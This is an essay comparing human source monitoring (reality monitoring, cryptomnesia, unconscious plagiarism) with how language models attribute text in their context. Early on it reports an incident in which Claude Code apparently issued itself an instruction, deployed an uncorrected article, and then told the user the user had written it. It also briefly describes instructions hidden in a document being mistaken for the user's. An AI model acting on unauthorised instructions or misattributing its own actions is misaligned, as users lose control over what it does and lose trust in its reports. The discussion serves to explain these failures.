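# Source monitoring in people and in language models: telling one's own words from words supplied by others

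## What does it mean to know where a piece of text came from?

In psychology, source monitoring is how people judge where a piece of information came from, such as whether they saw it, read it, heard it from a friend or only thought it. The term covers all kinds of memories, but much of the research concerns words, especially how people tell words they produced from words someone else supplied. The same question now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model works from a single running text that mixes its own earlier output with messages from its user, instructions from the company that deploys it, and the contents of files and web pages.

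Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to check the draft of an article and then publish it. The assistant opens the draft with a file-reading tool and lists five errors. The next words are "leave them as they are". If the user wrote those words, the assistant should publish the draft without correcting it, since the article is the user's and the errors may be deliberate. If the words come from the file, perhaps as a leftover note from one editor to another, they are part of the material under review, and the assistant should at most mention them. If the assistant produced the words itself, the user hasn't decided anything yet, and the assistant should wait for an answer. The words are the same in all three cases, so the assistant cannot decide what to do from their meaning alone.

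In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), Dwyer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to preview an article and name its five worst typos or errors. Claude named five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article uncorrected. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude said Dwyer had written the message. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer blamed the harness, the program that assembles what a model reads, runs its tools and passes on its output. Dwyer's explanation was that the harness had labelled Claude's internal reasoning as a message from the user. Readers then reported similar behaviour from other interfaces and other companies' models, which makes a fault in one harness a less complete explanation. The cause matters because the model made a source-monitoring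 error if it misread a correct record, but not if it correctly read a mislabelled one.

### Terms from the study of human memory

Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives some everyday cases. A person wonders whether they took their medication or just thought about taking it. Someone remembers a story about an alien invasion and has to work out whether it came from a tabloid or a news magazine. A witness has to decide whether they saw the defendant with a knife or heard about the knife afterwards.

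The medication case is an instance of reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that separates what a person generated internally from what they perceived. In the tabloid case, both possible sources lie outside the person. Wang (2018), in *Differential effects of emotion induced after encoding on item memory*, calls that kind of judgment external monitoring, and also describes internal monitoring, which tells one internal source from another, such as saying something aloud from only thinking it. The assistant with the draft is doing external monitoring when it decides between the user and the file, and reality monitoring when it decides whether it wrote the words itself.

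Item memory is remembering that something occurred, and source memory is remembering where it came from. In an example from *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, a diner remembers enjoying a dish but not which restaurant served it. The two kinds of memory can fail separately. According to research reviewed in *Control the source*, damage to the frontal lobes impairs source memory with little or no loss of item memory, and old age has a similar effect.

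Wang's own experiment found a milder separation in healthy students. They studied 84 words. They were shown the opposites of half the words and had to think of and type the opposites of the rest. Each student then watched a neutral, pleasant or distressing video. An hour after studying, those who had watched an emotional video were better at recognising the words than those who had watched the neutral one, but no better at remembering whether they had seen the opposite or thought of it. Each group had only 20 to 23 students, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on source memory.

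People make two kinds of error about whether something came from themselves or from outside. In an externalizing error, a person attributes something they produced to an outside source. For example, they think of an objection to a plan, and a month later they remember a colleague raising it. In an internalizing error, a person takes something from outside as their own, as when a songwriter believes they have composed a tune that they heard on the radio a year earlier. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay discuss it alongside eyewitness error in *Source Monitoring* (1993), which set out the general framework for the field.

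People are more likely to mistake words they supplied themselves for words they were given than the reverse. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) gave 45 adults familiar word pairs such as "Bacon and Eggs". Participants received either the whole pair or only the first word, in which case they had to supply the second. Afterwards they saw or heard the first word again and judged whether its partner had been perceived, imagined or new. When participants misjudged a word they had supplied, they often answered "perceived", but they were less likely to answer "imagined" when they misjudged a word they had received. This bias towards "perceived" held whether the words were spoken or silent, seen or heard.

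Dwyer's incident, if the model was at fault, was also an externalizing error, because Claude wrote the instruction and attributed it to the user. If an assistant instead mistook a note in the draft for its own decision, that would be an internalizing error. Mistaking the note for a message from the user would be neither, since the file and the user are both outside sources. This may be the most dangerous confusion, because it can lead an assistant to give the user's authority to an instruction that a stranger hid in a document.

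### What a language model reads

Before a model can process text, software splits the text into tokens. *Context Windows Aren't Memory* puts a token at roughly one word, or three to four characters. Given the tokens so far, the model calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. In symbols, if the sequence so far is x₁, x₂, …, xₜ, the model computes

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ),

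the probability of each candidate for position t + 1, given everything before it. The software selects a token using these probabilities and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model then calculates again with the longer sequence. A reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds of this. From the second round onwards, some of what the model reads is its own output.

The sequence the model reads is its context. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what counts towards it: the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from a developer), every message in the conversation, tool results, images, documents, descriptions of the available tools, and the output the model is generating. Anthropic's current models can take in up to a million tokens at a time.

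The model keeps nothing of the conversation outside its context. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes a default arrangement in which the developer's program resends the whole history with each request. The assistant that listed five errors in the draft can refer back to them only because the program sends its list back as text with the rest of the conversation.

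When the assistant must decide whether to publish, its context is one long sequence containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, the draft, the list of errors, and the words "leave them as they are", all in the same form. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* that only the role header distinguishes one entry from another. A role header, or role marker, is a short label that the software inserts to show whether a stretch of text belongs to the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Apart from these labels, the model can use only a passage's wording and its place in the conversation to tell where it came from.

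### Three meanings of "the model's own text"

When a person speaks, the words come out of their own mouth, in their own voice, at their own turn in the conversation. These three features normally occur together, so "my words" needs no further definition. For a language model, one can occur without the others, so "the model's own text" has at least three meanings.

A language model's "own words" can mean self-generated text, which the model produced, wherever it now appears. The phrase can also mean assistant-role text, which appears in the model's turn, or text in the model's usual style. Someone else may have written either of these.

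The gap between self-generated and assistant-role text is an ordinary feature of the software. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, and that they may write such messages themselves. With Claude 4.5 and earlier models, a developer can even write the first words of the reply that Claude is about to give. Claude then continues from there, so that one assistant message has two authors. (Newer Claude models reject requests of this kind, though they still accept earlier assistant messages from other hands.)

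A text's style can be evidence of who generated it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could tell its own writing from that of people and other models with very high accuracy, often from a sentence or two. Style is weaker evidence when someone imitates the model or the model imitates someone else.

Text in the draft-checking conversation could combine the three properties in several ways:

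| Text | Did the model generate it? | Is it in the assistant role? | Is it in the model's usual style? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of five errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An earlier "assistant" reply that the developer wrote by hand | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A paragraph of the draft that the model wrote last week, now back in a tool result | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Leave them as they are", if the model wrote it in the manner of a user | Yes | Yes, unless the harness mislabels it | No |
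| A paragraph by a person who writes like a chatbot | No | No | Yes |

The model generated last week's paragraph, but in the present conversation it is supplied text, part of a document that the user wants checked. Even if the model correctly recognises its own style, it would be wrong to check the paragraph less strictly or to mistake a remark in it for its own current plan.

Researchers also mean different things by a model's "own" text, and results for one meaning may not hold for another. Li and colleagues place the same text in an assistant, a user and a system message and compare how the model treats it. They therefore measure the effect of the assistant role, and they point out that the model need not have generated the text. They chose this design because a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is its context, which assigns sources by role. The design is sensible for studying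 how a model uses that record, but it cannot show whether a model would recognize its own sentences if someone moved them into a user message.

### A verbatim record and a reconstructed memory

The main difference between people and models is the information each has to work with. Johnson and Mitchell explain that a memory typically carries no label for its origin, so the person infers the source from such things as how vivid the memory is. People also forget the content. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, cite an earlier experiment in which participants recalled 16.7% of their own contributions to a conversation and 12.7% of their partner's after a week. In another study they cite, the figures were 5.6% and 2.6% after three or four days. Researchers in this field usually count ideas, not exact words, so even successful recall is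 often paraphrase. Someone trying to remember how a conversation about a draft ended may have to recall that anybody said to leave the errors alone before working out who said it.

In the standard setup, a language model's context preserves earlier turns in full, including punctuation, with role markers attached. The model therefore doesn't have to recover the words, only determine whose they are. Each role marker appears once, at the start of a turn, like a speaker's name in a transcript.

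Language models can misread the text in their context, and Anthropic warns that their accuracy and recall degrade as the context grows. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six openly available models with a word-pair task like the one Garrison and colleagues gave to people. When the question about a word's source came immediately after the word, the models identified all the words they had generated. In a second experiment, the questions came only after a block of 10 or 20 pairs. Without feedback on their answers, the models correctly attributed 38% of their own words and 76% of the supplied ones. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, still distinguished the two sources well, but most of the others were close to chance.

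This looks like a strong externalizing bias, but there are two reasons for caution. A model that merely preferred the answer "external" would produce much of the same gap. Ranjan and colleagues also left the context length at their software's default setting. If that default was shorter than the conversation, the earliest pairs had dropped out of the context by the time of the test, and the models were guessing about words they could no longer read. The experiment does show that a perfect score on words just produced is a poor guide to how a model will do later in a conversation.

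The record is not always verbatim either. When a conversation grows too long, a harness may shorten it by compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older turns with a summary that Claude writes. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains a version in which the summary replaces the entire history as a single assistant message, and the developer may have a cheaper model write it. That message can be the model's "own text" in some of the three meanings but not in others.

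Compaction can also remove the role marker from the user's words. If the user did say "leave them as they are", the sentence may survive only as a paraphrase in the assistant's turn, such as "the user wants the errors kept". If the summary wrongly attributes the assistant's words to the user, the model has no earlier text to check it against, and relies on a reconstruction almost as much as a person would. Anthropic lists tasks that require precise recall of early details among the less suitable uses for this kind of compaction.

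## How do people work out where a memory came from?

An editor may remember the sentence "leave the errors as they are" but be unable to say at once whether a colleague said it or the editor only thought it. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a model of how people settle such cases. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended the model to judgments between any two sources. Psychologists call the extended model the source-monitoring framework.

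Its central claim is that memories have no source labels, so the editor has to infer the source from whatever else came to mind with the sentence, perhaps a tone of voice, a room and a feeling of irritation. Even a remembered voice is only evidence, because people can imagine voices too.

### The evidence in a memory

Garrison and colleagues sort the evidence for a memory's source into contextual detail (where and when), sensory detail (such as colour or pitch), meaning and emotion, and cognitive operations (the mental work of reasoning, searching for a word or building an image). If someone remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, the story more likely came from the radio than from television.

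Reality monitoring is possible because memories of thoughts and memories of perceptions usually differ in what they contain. A memory of something heard tends to contain more sensory and contextual detail, while a memory of something thought tends to contain more traces of the thinking that produced it. *The Similarity of Brain Activity Associated with True and False Recognition Memory* cites studies in which people rated their memories of words from a list. They reported less auditory detail, and fewer remembered feelings and reactions, for words they wrongly believed they had heard than for words they had in fact heard. These differences hold only on average, and a vivid daydream can have more sensory detail than a remark half heard across a room.

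Johnson and Raye suggested that people either weigh up the features of a memory or compare it with other memories whose origin they know. The weighing can be written in a simplified form as

E = w₁S + w₂C − w₃M,

where S is the amount of sensory detail, C the contextual detail, M the traces of mental work, and the w's are the weights a person gives to each. The person answers "I heard it" if E is above some criterion k, and "I thought it" if E is below. Errors can then arise in two ways. The memory may be untypical of its source, or the person may be using weights or a criterion that don't suit the case. The framework leaves both the weights and the criterion free to change from one occasion to the next, and its critics can fairly complain about that.

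### A quick judgment and a slower one

People make most source judgments quickly, often without noticing. Earhart and Roberts (2014), in *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, call these heuristic judgments and give the example of knowing who said something because the words are remembered in that person's voice. If the editor remembers the sentence in the colleague's voice, the editor concludes that the colleague said it. The judgment depends only on whether the memory has enough of the right kind of detail.

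A systematic judgment takes longer, because the person retrieves other memories and reasons about what could have happened. The editor recalls that the conversation took place on a Tuesday and that the colleague first opened the draft on the Thursday, so the colleague can't have said the sentence in that conversation. Then the editor remembers walking to work that morning and rehearsing the conversation, including the colleague's likely replies. The sentence was probably one of those replies. In this kind of judgment, the person checks whether a source fits with everything else they know, and can use evidence from outside memory. Garrison and colleagues mention a train ticket or the report of someone else who was there, and the editor could look for an email.

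The slower judgment isn't always better. If the editor is wrong about the Thursday, careful reasoning will overturn a correct first impression. The editor may also rely partly on what the colleague would typically say, which is closer to guessing than to remembering.

Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* lists several things that move people from one kind of judgment to the other: serious consequences if they are wrong, their goals at the time, their biases and their beliefs about how memory works. An editor who just wants to tell a funny story about the draft will go by the voice alone, but one who is about to blame the colleague for errors in print has a reason to check the dates. People also have to be capable of the slower process. Earhart and Roberts suggest that young children may not be able to coordinate its steps, and note that on many source tasks children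 don't match adults until about age ten.

### Remembering the work of producing a word

If traces of mental work help people identify their own words, someone who helped produce a set of words should be better than a bystander at remembering where each one came from. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had pairs of students take turns producing single words while other students listened. In both experiments, the speakers were later better than the listeners at identifying who had produced each word. Speakers could draw on memories of coming up with a word, while listeners had to tell two other people's words apart. The result fits the framework, though the speakers may simply have been paying closer attention.

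Garrison and colleagues cite evidence that people judge the origin of a word or image more accurately when it took more mental operations to produce. An idea that comes without effort leaves little memory of having produced it, so people should be especially likely to wrongly attribute it to an outside source.

### "It had to be you"

People also use the absence of such traces as evidence. In a 1983 experiment by Foley, Johnson and Raye, participants heard some words and said others aloud. When they mistook a new word for an old one on a later test, they tended to answer that they had heard it rather than said it. The researchers proposed that people expect to remember their own words better than other people's, so if a word seems vaguely familiar but they don't remember saying it, they infer that it came from the other person. Johnson, Raye and colleagues had earlier named this the "it had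 to be you" effect.

Dodson and Schacter (2001), in *If I had said it I would have remembered it*, tested whether people use the same expectation to decide whether they have studied a word before. They gave 42 students lists of related words, such as "tired" and "dream", that left out an obvious related word, such as "sleep". All the students saw the words on a screen. Half also heard them through headphones, and the other half said them aloud. Those who heard the words wrongly recognised 72% of the missing words, about the same rate as for words that were on the lists. Those who said the words aloud wrongly recognised 51%, although they did no worse on the words that were on the lists. They seem to have rejected more of the missing words because they couldn't remember saying them.

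Speaking might instead have given the students a better memory of each list, so that they could mentally run through it and notice that "sleep" wasn't there. To check this, Dodson and Schacter had 27 more students say half the lists and hear the other half. A better memory for spoken lists should still have protected against errors on those lists, but the students wrongly recognised 58% of the companions of spoken lists and 57% of the companions of heard ones. The protection therefore seems to come from a rule that people apply during the test.

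Dodson and Schacter also concluded that people kept using the rule when it was no longer reliable, since both figures were well below the 72% of the first experiment. This conclusion is weaker, because the second group of students may just have been more cautious. They were also about half as likely to accept comparable words from lists they had never studied (14%, against 28% or 29%).

Hoffman (1997), in *Role of memory strength in reality monitoring decisions*, showed that the bias can reverse. With words, people remembered the imagined ones better and attributed their false recognitions to perception, as usual. With pictures, they remembered the perceived ones better and attributed false recognitions to imagination. Hoffman concluded that people attribute a false recognition to whichever source leaves the weaker memories. On this view, "it had to be you" is a special case that depends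 on one's own words being more memorable, rather than on anything particular to the self.

### Imagining in someone else's voice

The framework predicts that people will confuse thoughts with perceptions more often when the two resemble each other. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, tested this by changing only the voice in which people imagined words. Each of 24 students heard a lab assistant say some words and imagined others. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in the assistant's voice, and a third in the voice of someone else they had heard read a paragraph aloud. After about three minutes of chat, the experimenter read out the 30 old words mixed with 30 new ones, and the students said whether each was heard, imagined or new.

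To measure source memory separately from recognition, the researchers took only the old words that each student recognised and calculated the proportion the student assigned to the right source. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Voice in which students imagined the words | Source score | Imagined words called "imagined" | Imagined words called "heard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 0.89 | 79% | 12% |
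| A third person's | 0.78 | 56% | 17% |
| The assistant's | 0.62 | 34% | 44% |

The third voice controls for sensory detail. Imagining anyone else's voice might take more detail than imagining one's own, which alone could make the memory seem more like a perception. Students who imagined the third person's voice presumably supplied as much detail as those who imagined the assistant's, but they made fewer errors, so resemblance to the assistant's voice mattered too.

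Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from students judging imagined words as heard. In every group, they misjudged only 7% to 12% of the heard words as imagined. A criterion based on sensory detail would produce this pattern, because imagining words in the assistant's voice gives them perception-like detail without changing the heard words.

The groups had only seven to nine students each. In a second experiment, 15 women heard the assistant only on tape, and each imagined some words in her own voice and some in the assistant's. The scores were 0.75 for their own voices and 0.64 for the assistant's, a smaller difference in the same direction. The editor who rehearsed a colleague's replies on the way to work was in much the same position as the students who imagined the assistant speaking.

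These experiments also roughly measure the "it had to be you" bias. In the first, students who imagined words in their own voice called 15% of the new words "heard" and only 2% "imagined". The bias disappeared in the second, where the women called 7% of new words "heard" and 10% "imagined". They had imagined twice as many words as they had heard, so "imagined" was the better guess if they were guessing.

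### Does a vivid imagination make it worse?

If imagined sensory detail causes people to confuse imagination with perception, people with strong mental imagery should do so more often. Johnson and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which people saw and imagined pictures of familiar objects, then estimated how often they had seen each one. The more often they had imagined a picture, the higher their estimate, and good imagers were worse than poor imagers at distinguishing seeing a picture from imagining it.

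Nuest's 1993 master's thesis on eyewitness memory, *And That's the Way It Was*, found a similar pattern. People with strong imagery remembered a photograph better than others did, but they were also more easily misled by a false description of it. *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, by Henkel and Franklin, reports three studies in which people more often claimed to have seen an imagined object if it looked like, or was related in meaning to, another object they had seen.

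More recent work on false memories is consistent with this but doesn't isolate vividness as the cause. Nautilus' *What Makes a Memory Real* describes a study in which 52% of participants came to believe in an incident that the psychologist Greene and her colleagues had made up. According to the article, a false memory seems more real the more vividly a person imagines it. But the researchers had also told these participants that the event had happened, and trust in the researchers could account for some of the 52%. The experiments with imagined voices are old and small, but they are better evidence on this point because those researchers controlled what people imagined.

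### How the question changes the answer

In the 1970s Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed that people who receive false information after an event often report it as part of the event. In one experiment, people saw slides of a red car at a stop sign or a yield sign, then answered a question that mentioned the wrong sign. Many later picked the slide with the wrong sign as the one they had seen. Loftus thought the new information had overwritten the old.

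Lindsay and Johnson suspected in 1989 that some of these errors came from the test. As Nuest recounts the experiment, people looked at a picture and then read a text about it. Half read an accurate text, and half read one that mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. Half of each group then took a yes/no test, which asked whether each object had been in the picture. The rest took a source test, which asked whether each object had appeared in the picture, in the text, in both or in neither. Misled people made more errors than the others on the yes/no test, but not on the source test.

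People who knew that an object came from the text might still have answered "yes" because they assumed the text was accurate. In a second experiment, Lindsay and Johnson therefore changed the yes/no test to ask whether people remembered seeing the object. They also removed a hint in the source test's instructions that some objects had appeared only in the text. The results were the same. Nuest repeated the second experiment with a week's delay before the test, and the source test still prevented the effect. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* also reports that the source test prevented the effect, in an experiment with 128 people.

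According to the framework, a yes/no question lets people answer from familiarity, and the objects in the text were familiar. A question about source makes them look for details that would distinguish an object they had seen from one they had read about. If this is right, many misled people still had the information they needed but weren't using it. The experiment is less decisive about overwriting, because its false objects were additions to the picture and there was often no original detail for them to overwrite.

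Earhart and Roberts found a comparable effect of test format in young children. They had 263 children aged four to eight watch a science demonstration and a story about the human body, and interviewed them four to seven days later. Some children answered questions about one source at a time, and others considered both together. Children aged four to six were more accurate when they considered both. The seven- and eight-year-olds did better overall, and the format made no difference to them, perhaps because they compared the sources without being prompted.

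Testing people on an event can make them better or worse at telling where their memories of it came from. *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* reports three experiments on the effect of taking a test before the final one. The earlier test helped people distinguish sources when every item on the final test had come from only one source, but made them more confused when some items had appeared in several.

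### What brain imaging adds

Reviews of brain-imaging studies have long described the medial anterior prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead, as important for reality monitoring. Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality-monitoring*, explain that this conclusion needed checking because most of the studies had looked for activity only in a region the researchers had picked beforehand, so they couldn't have found it elsewhere.

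Lavallé and colleagues therefore limited their meta-analysis to studies that examined the whole brain and compared memories of self-generated material with memories of material from outside. Nine studies qualified, with 172 healthy participants in total. Under a lenient statistical threshold, the pooled results pointed to the right side of the expected prefrontal region, lobule VI of the cerebellum, and fibres connected with the thalamus. But a whole-brain analysis makes so many comparisons that some will look significant by chance, and few regions remained significant after a correction for this. They attribute this to the small number of studies, and cite a simulation in which the lenient threshold best balanced false alarms against misses. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex improved people's reality monitoring, which gives the prefrontal finding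 some independent support.

They also analyzed 12 studies in which people judged whether a movement or sound was their own while it was happening. Lobule VI appeared in both analyses. They suggest that the pattern of brain activity from producing something may persist in the memory of it, which would give the framework's "cognitive operations" a physical basis. The idea is interesting, but two tasks can use the same region for different reasons.

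*Separable forms of reality monitoring supported by anterior prefrontal cortex* reports that the medial anterior prefrontal cortex was more active when people recalled whether they or the experimenter had carried out a task than when they recalled whether they had perceived or imagined something. This result bears more directly on how people tell their own words from someone else's. It suggests that the two judgments may be partly different, even though psychologists call both "reality monitoring". It doesn't show how people weigh one cue against another, and it is compatible with most rival theories.

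### Could any result prove the framework wrong?

A critic can say that the framework merely lists factors that might matter. Under it, people can draw on many kinds of detail, weight them as the occasion requires, set their criterion at any level, and switch to deliberate reasoning if the stakes are high. That flexibility lets it explain almost any result after the fact.

Neither possible result of the experiment by Garrison and colleagues would have refuted the framework. They compared words that people spoke aloud with words they said silently to themselves. Speaking improved source judgments, which suggests that it adds something different to perceived and self-generated words. If speaking had made the judgments worse, that would have suggested that speaking every word made the two kinds more alike. The researchers were open about having no firm prediction.

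Hoffman's findings with pictures raise a similar difficulty. A defender of the framework can plausibly say that people know pictures are memorable, expect to remember the ones they saw, and so attribute a faint memory to imagination. But with that explanation, the framework fits the original bias and its reversal equally well. To test it against Hoffman's simpler account, researchers would need a case in which people are wrong about which memories are stronger, so that their beliefs and the actual strength of the memories predict opposite biases.

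In *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, Huang and Shanks describe several competing theories that make more specific claims. Most dual-process theories treat familiarity as a matter of degree and recollection as all or nothing. In one version, familiarity can't help a person tell two sources apart when both are equally familiar. Single-system theories have only one scale of memory strength. In global matching models, a person compares a test word, together with features of a possible source, to everything in memory at once and adds up the similarities. These models predict a close relationship between recognising a word and remembering its source.

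Huang and Shanks tested the role of familiarity by showing people words that gradually became clear on a screen. People identified a word faster when they also remembered its source correctly. This is hard to explain if only recollection contributes to source memory. The source-monitoring framework can explain it by adding ease of processing to its list of cues, but the result doesn't follow from the framework.

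The framework makes firm predictions once researchers specify the task, and this is the best reply to the critic. Before the imagined-voice experiment, Johnson and colleagues predicted that source judgments would be easiest when people imagined words in their own voice and hardest when they imagined them in the speaker's voice. If the voice had made no difference, or if using the speaker's voice had improved accuracy, the result would have counted against their account of reality monitoring. Garrison and colleagues left one question open, but they also predicted that self-generated words would be harder to tell from heard words than from read words, because people in their experiment said every word to themselves or aloud. Source judgments were less accurate for heard material, as they predicted.

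People who see a list of related words are less likely to falsely recognise a related word that was not on the list than people who hear it. In *The modality effect in false recognition*, Pierce, Gallo and colleagues (2005) compared three explanations for this difference. People might identify the missing word while studying, or seeing the words might change how people relate them to one another. Pierce and colleagues argued for a third explanation, source monitoring, in which people use remembered visual detail to reject the missing word during the test. If so, the advantage of seeing the words should disappear on a test of meaning alone, where visual detail doesn't help. It did, and only the monitoring explanation predicted the results of both experiments.

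The framework is better understood as a recipe for making theories than as a single theory. It rules out little until a researcher specifies which cues are available, how similar the sources are on those cues and what the test requires. This is a weakness when the researcher adds those details after seeing the data, but a theory that includes them from the start can be contradicted by the data.

The claim that memories have no source labels is the hardest part to test. The effect of an imagined voice is evidence against a reliable label, because a label reading "imagined" would be the same whichever voice a person had used. But it doesn't rule out a label that people sometimes lose. Someone who had lost it might guess from the voice, and would then make more errors after imagining the speaker's voice than after imagining their own, as the students did. Most tests present a word without its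 source, so Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, devised a test meant to give people better access to whatever source information they have stored. Even success on such a test wouldn't prove that labels exist, because a person might have stored the speaker's voice and inferred the source from it.

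## Why do people mix up who said what?

Conversation removes many of the cues that people use to tell sources apart. When an editor and a colleague discuss a draft, they talk about the same sentences in similar words, in the same room and within the same ten minutes. The editor can't later infer that a remark about the third paragraph came from the colleague, because both of them commented on that paragraph.

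Turns in a conversation also follow one another within a fraction of a second, so people often start planning a reply while the other person is still talking, which takes attention away from listening. In *Who Said What?*, Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects memory in mock police interviews with several witnesses. They asked 102 university students and staff to play the interviewer and watch recordings of five women describing the same attack in a nightclub. Each woman gave four details that the others did not, such as the name of the club. Half the participants only watched, and half also wrote down follow-up questions during each account. After five minutes of number puzzles, everyone answered 20 multiple-choice questions about the details and said which witness had supplied each one.

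Participants who wrote questions remembered fewer details than the other group (77% against 83%). Both groups were poor at naming the witness, choosing correctly 40% and 43% of the time when guessing among five witnesses would give 20%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. They got both the detail and the witness right for 34% and 38% of the 20 details, or about 45% of the details each group had remembered. Planning a question therefore seems mainly to have weakened memory for what was said, rather than for who said it.

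Source memory may still suffer slightly, since the experiment was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The participants also never had to speak to the witnesses, and real conversation is more demanding. But even people who only listened forgot who had said most of the details. The five witnesses were women of similar age telling overlapping stories, which probably made them harder to tell apart.

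### Unconscious plagiarism in the laboratory

Hanway's participants were sorting out other people's words, but in most conversations people also have to separate their own contributions from everyone else's. In 1989 the psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised the standard way to study this. They were interested in cryptomnesia, or inadvertent plagiarism, which later researchers usually call unconscious plagiarism.

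The procedure has three stages. First, a group of people take turns naming members of a category, such as sports, and try not to repeat anything already said. Next, each person tries to recall only the items they contributed. Finally, each person tries to name more members of the category that nobody has mentioned. A person can plagiarise by repeating someone else's item in the first stage, listing it as their own in the second, or offering it as new in the third.

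Elliman's *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (2009) reports that Brown and Murphy found more plagiarism than chance would produce at all three stages. It was most common, at 9%, when people were producing new items. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives the range across the experiments as 3% to 9% of answers. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes a summary by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, in which 75% of participants listed at least one item of someone else's as their own and 70% plagiarised at least once when producing new items. These higher figures are compatible with the low rates per answer because they count people who made at least one error. If each answer has an 8% chance of being somebody else's, a person who gives 16 answers has about a 74% chance of at least one error.

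Some of these errors may not have been sincere. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) points out that Brown and Murphy required a fixed number of answers. A participant who remembered only three of their four items might have filled the last space with an answer they doubted or even knew was wrong. Later researchers usually let people leave blanks and still found plagiarism.

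The rate of plagiarism also depends on the task. Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999), in *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*, describe an earlier experiment in which small groups suggested ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each person had to think of four new ideas on each topic. About 20% of these ideas had already come up in the first session. The participants then saw the old ideas mixed with new ones and said who had contributed each. On that test, plagiarism ranged from less than 1% to a few per cent.

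So people often failed to use information they had, as misled eyewitnesses did on yes/no tests. Someone trying to think of a good idea is judging whether it would work, and may never ask where it came from. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one is a share of the ideas people came up with and the other is a share of the ideas they were shown. People may also have reinvented some of the 20%. A student who thinks on two occasions about how to improve a university may think of cheaper parking both times, without remembering that anybody suggested it.

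### Improving someone else's idea

Outside the laboratory, people usually work on an idea between hearing it and claiming it as their own. Stark, Perfect and Newstead therefore added a stage to Brown and Murphy's procedure in *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (2005). After a group had suggested ideas in a creative task, participants imagined and rated a quarter of the ideas, thought of improvements to another quarter, heard another quarter again, and did nothing with the rest. They returned a week later to recall their own ideas and produce new ones.

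Imagining and improving had the same effect on most measures. Both helped people recall their own ideas and made them less likely to offer an old idea as new. But only improving made people more likely to claim another person's idea as their own. In a second experiment, Stark and her colleagues offered money for avoiding plagiarism and saw the same pattern. Elliman reports that nobody in that experiment earned the reward.

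The researchers think people mistake the mental work of improving an idea for the work of having it. Suppose the colleague proposes cutting the draft's opening, and the editor works out which sentences to keep and how to join them. When the editor later thinks of the cut, they remember the effort of solving a problem, much as they would if they had proposed it. If they had pictured the shortened page instead, they would have a visual memory, which is easier to tell apart from the memory of having the idea.

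A simpler theory is that people claim the ideas they remember most strongly. Elliman describes Marsh and Bower's version of it and evidence that the words people plagiarise are more active in memory than the ones they don't. But imagining an idea helped people remember it as much as improving it did, without leading them to claim it, so memory strength can't be the whole explanation.

Improving an idea also changes it, so the changes themselves might explain why people later claim the idea as their own. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) review their attempts to rule out such explanations. One is that improved ideas are richer in detail. In *Elaboration inflation* (2006), participants imagined ideas that someone else had already improved, and plagiarised them no more than ideas left alone. Another is that improved ideas are better. To test this, Perfect and Stark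 gave participants arbitrary ratings of the ideas, said they came from judges, and asked for up to three improvements depending on the rating. The number of improvements predicted how often people later claimed an idea as their own, but the rating did not.

The 2012 experiments tested a third possibility, that people adapt an idea to their own lives and later take the personal details as a sign that the idea was theirs. Groups of four suggested unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Each participant then improved some ideas for their own use and others for use by an adult over 65. A second experiment used ideas about student life. The table gives the average number of other people's ideas, out of 12 of each kind, that participants listed as their own a week later.

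| What the participant did with the idea | Uses for objects (27 people) | Student life (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Imagined it | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Improved it for their own use | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Improved it for an older adult | 1.35 | 1.59 |

It made no difference whom the improvement was for. The absolute numbers are small, but each participant had contributed only four of the ideas in each row. Of the improved ideas that people listed as their own, more than a third in the first experiment and about two fifths in the second were someone else's.

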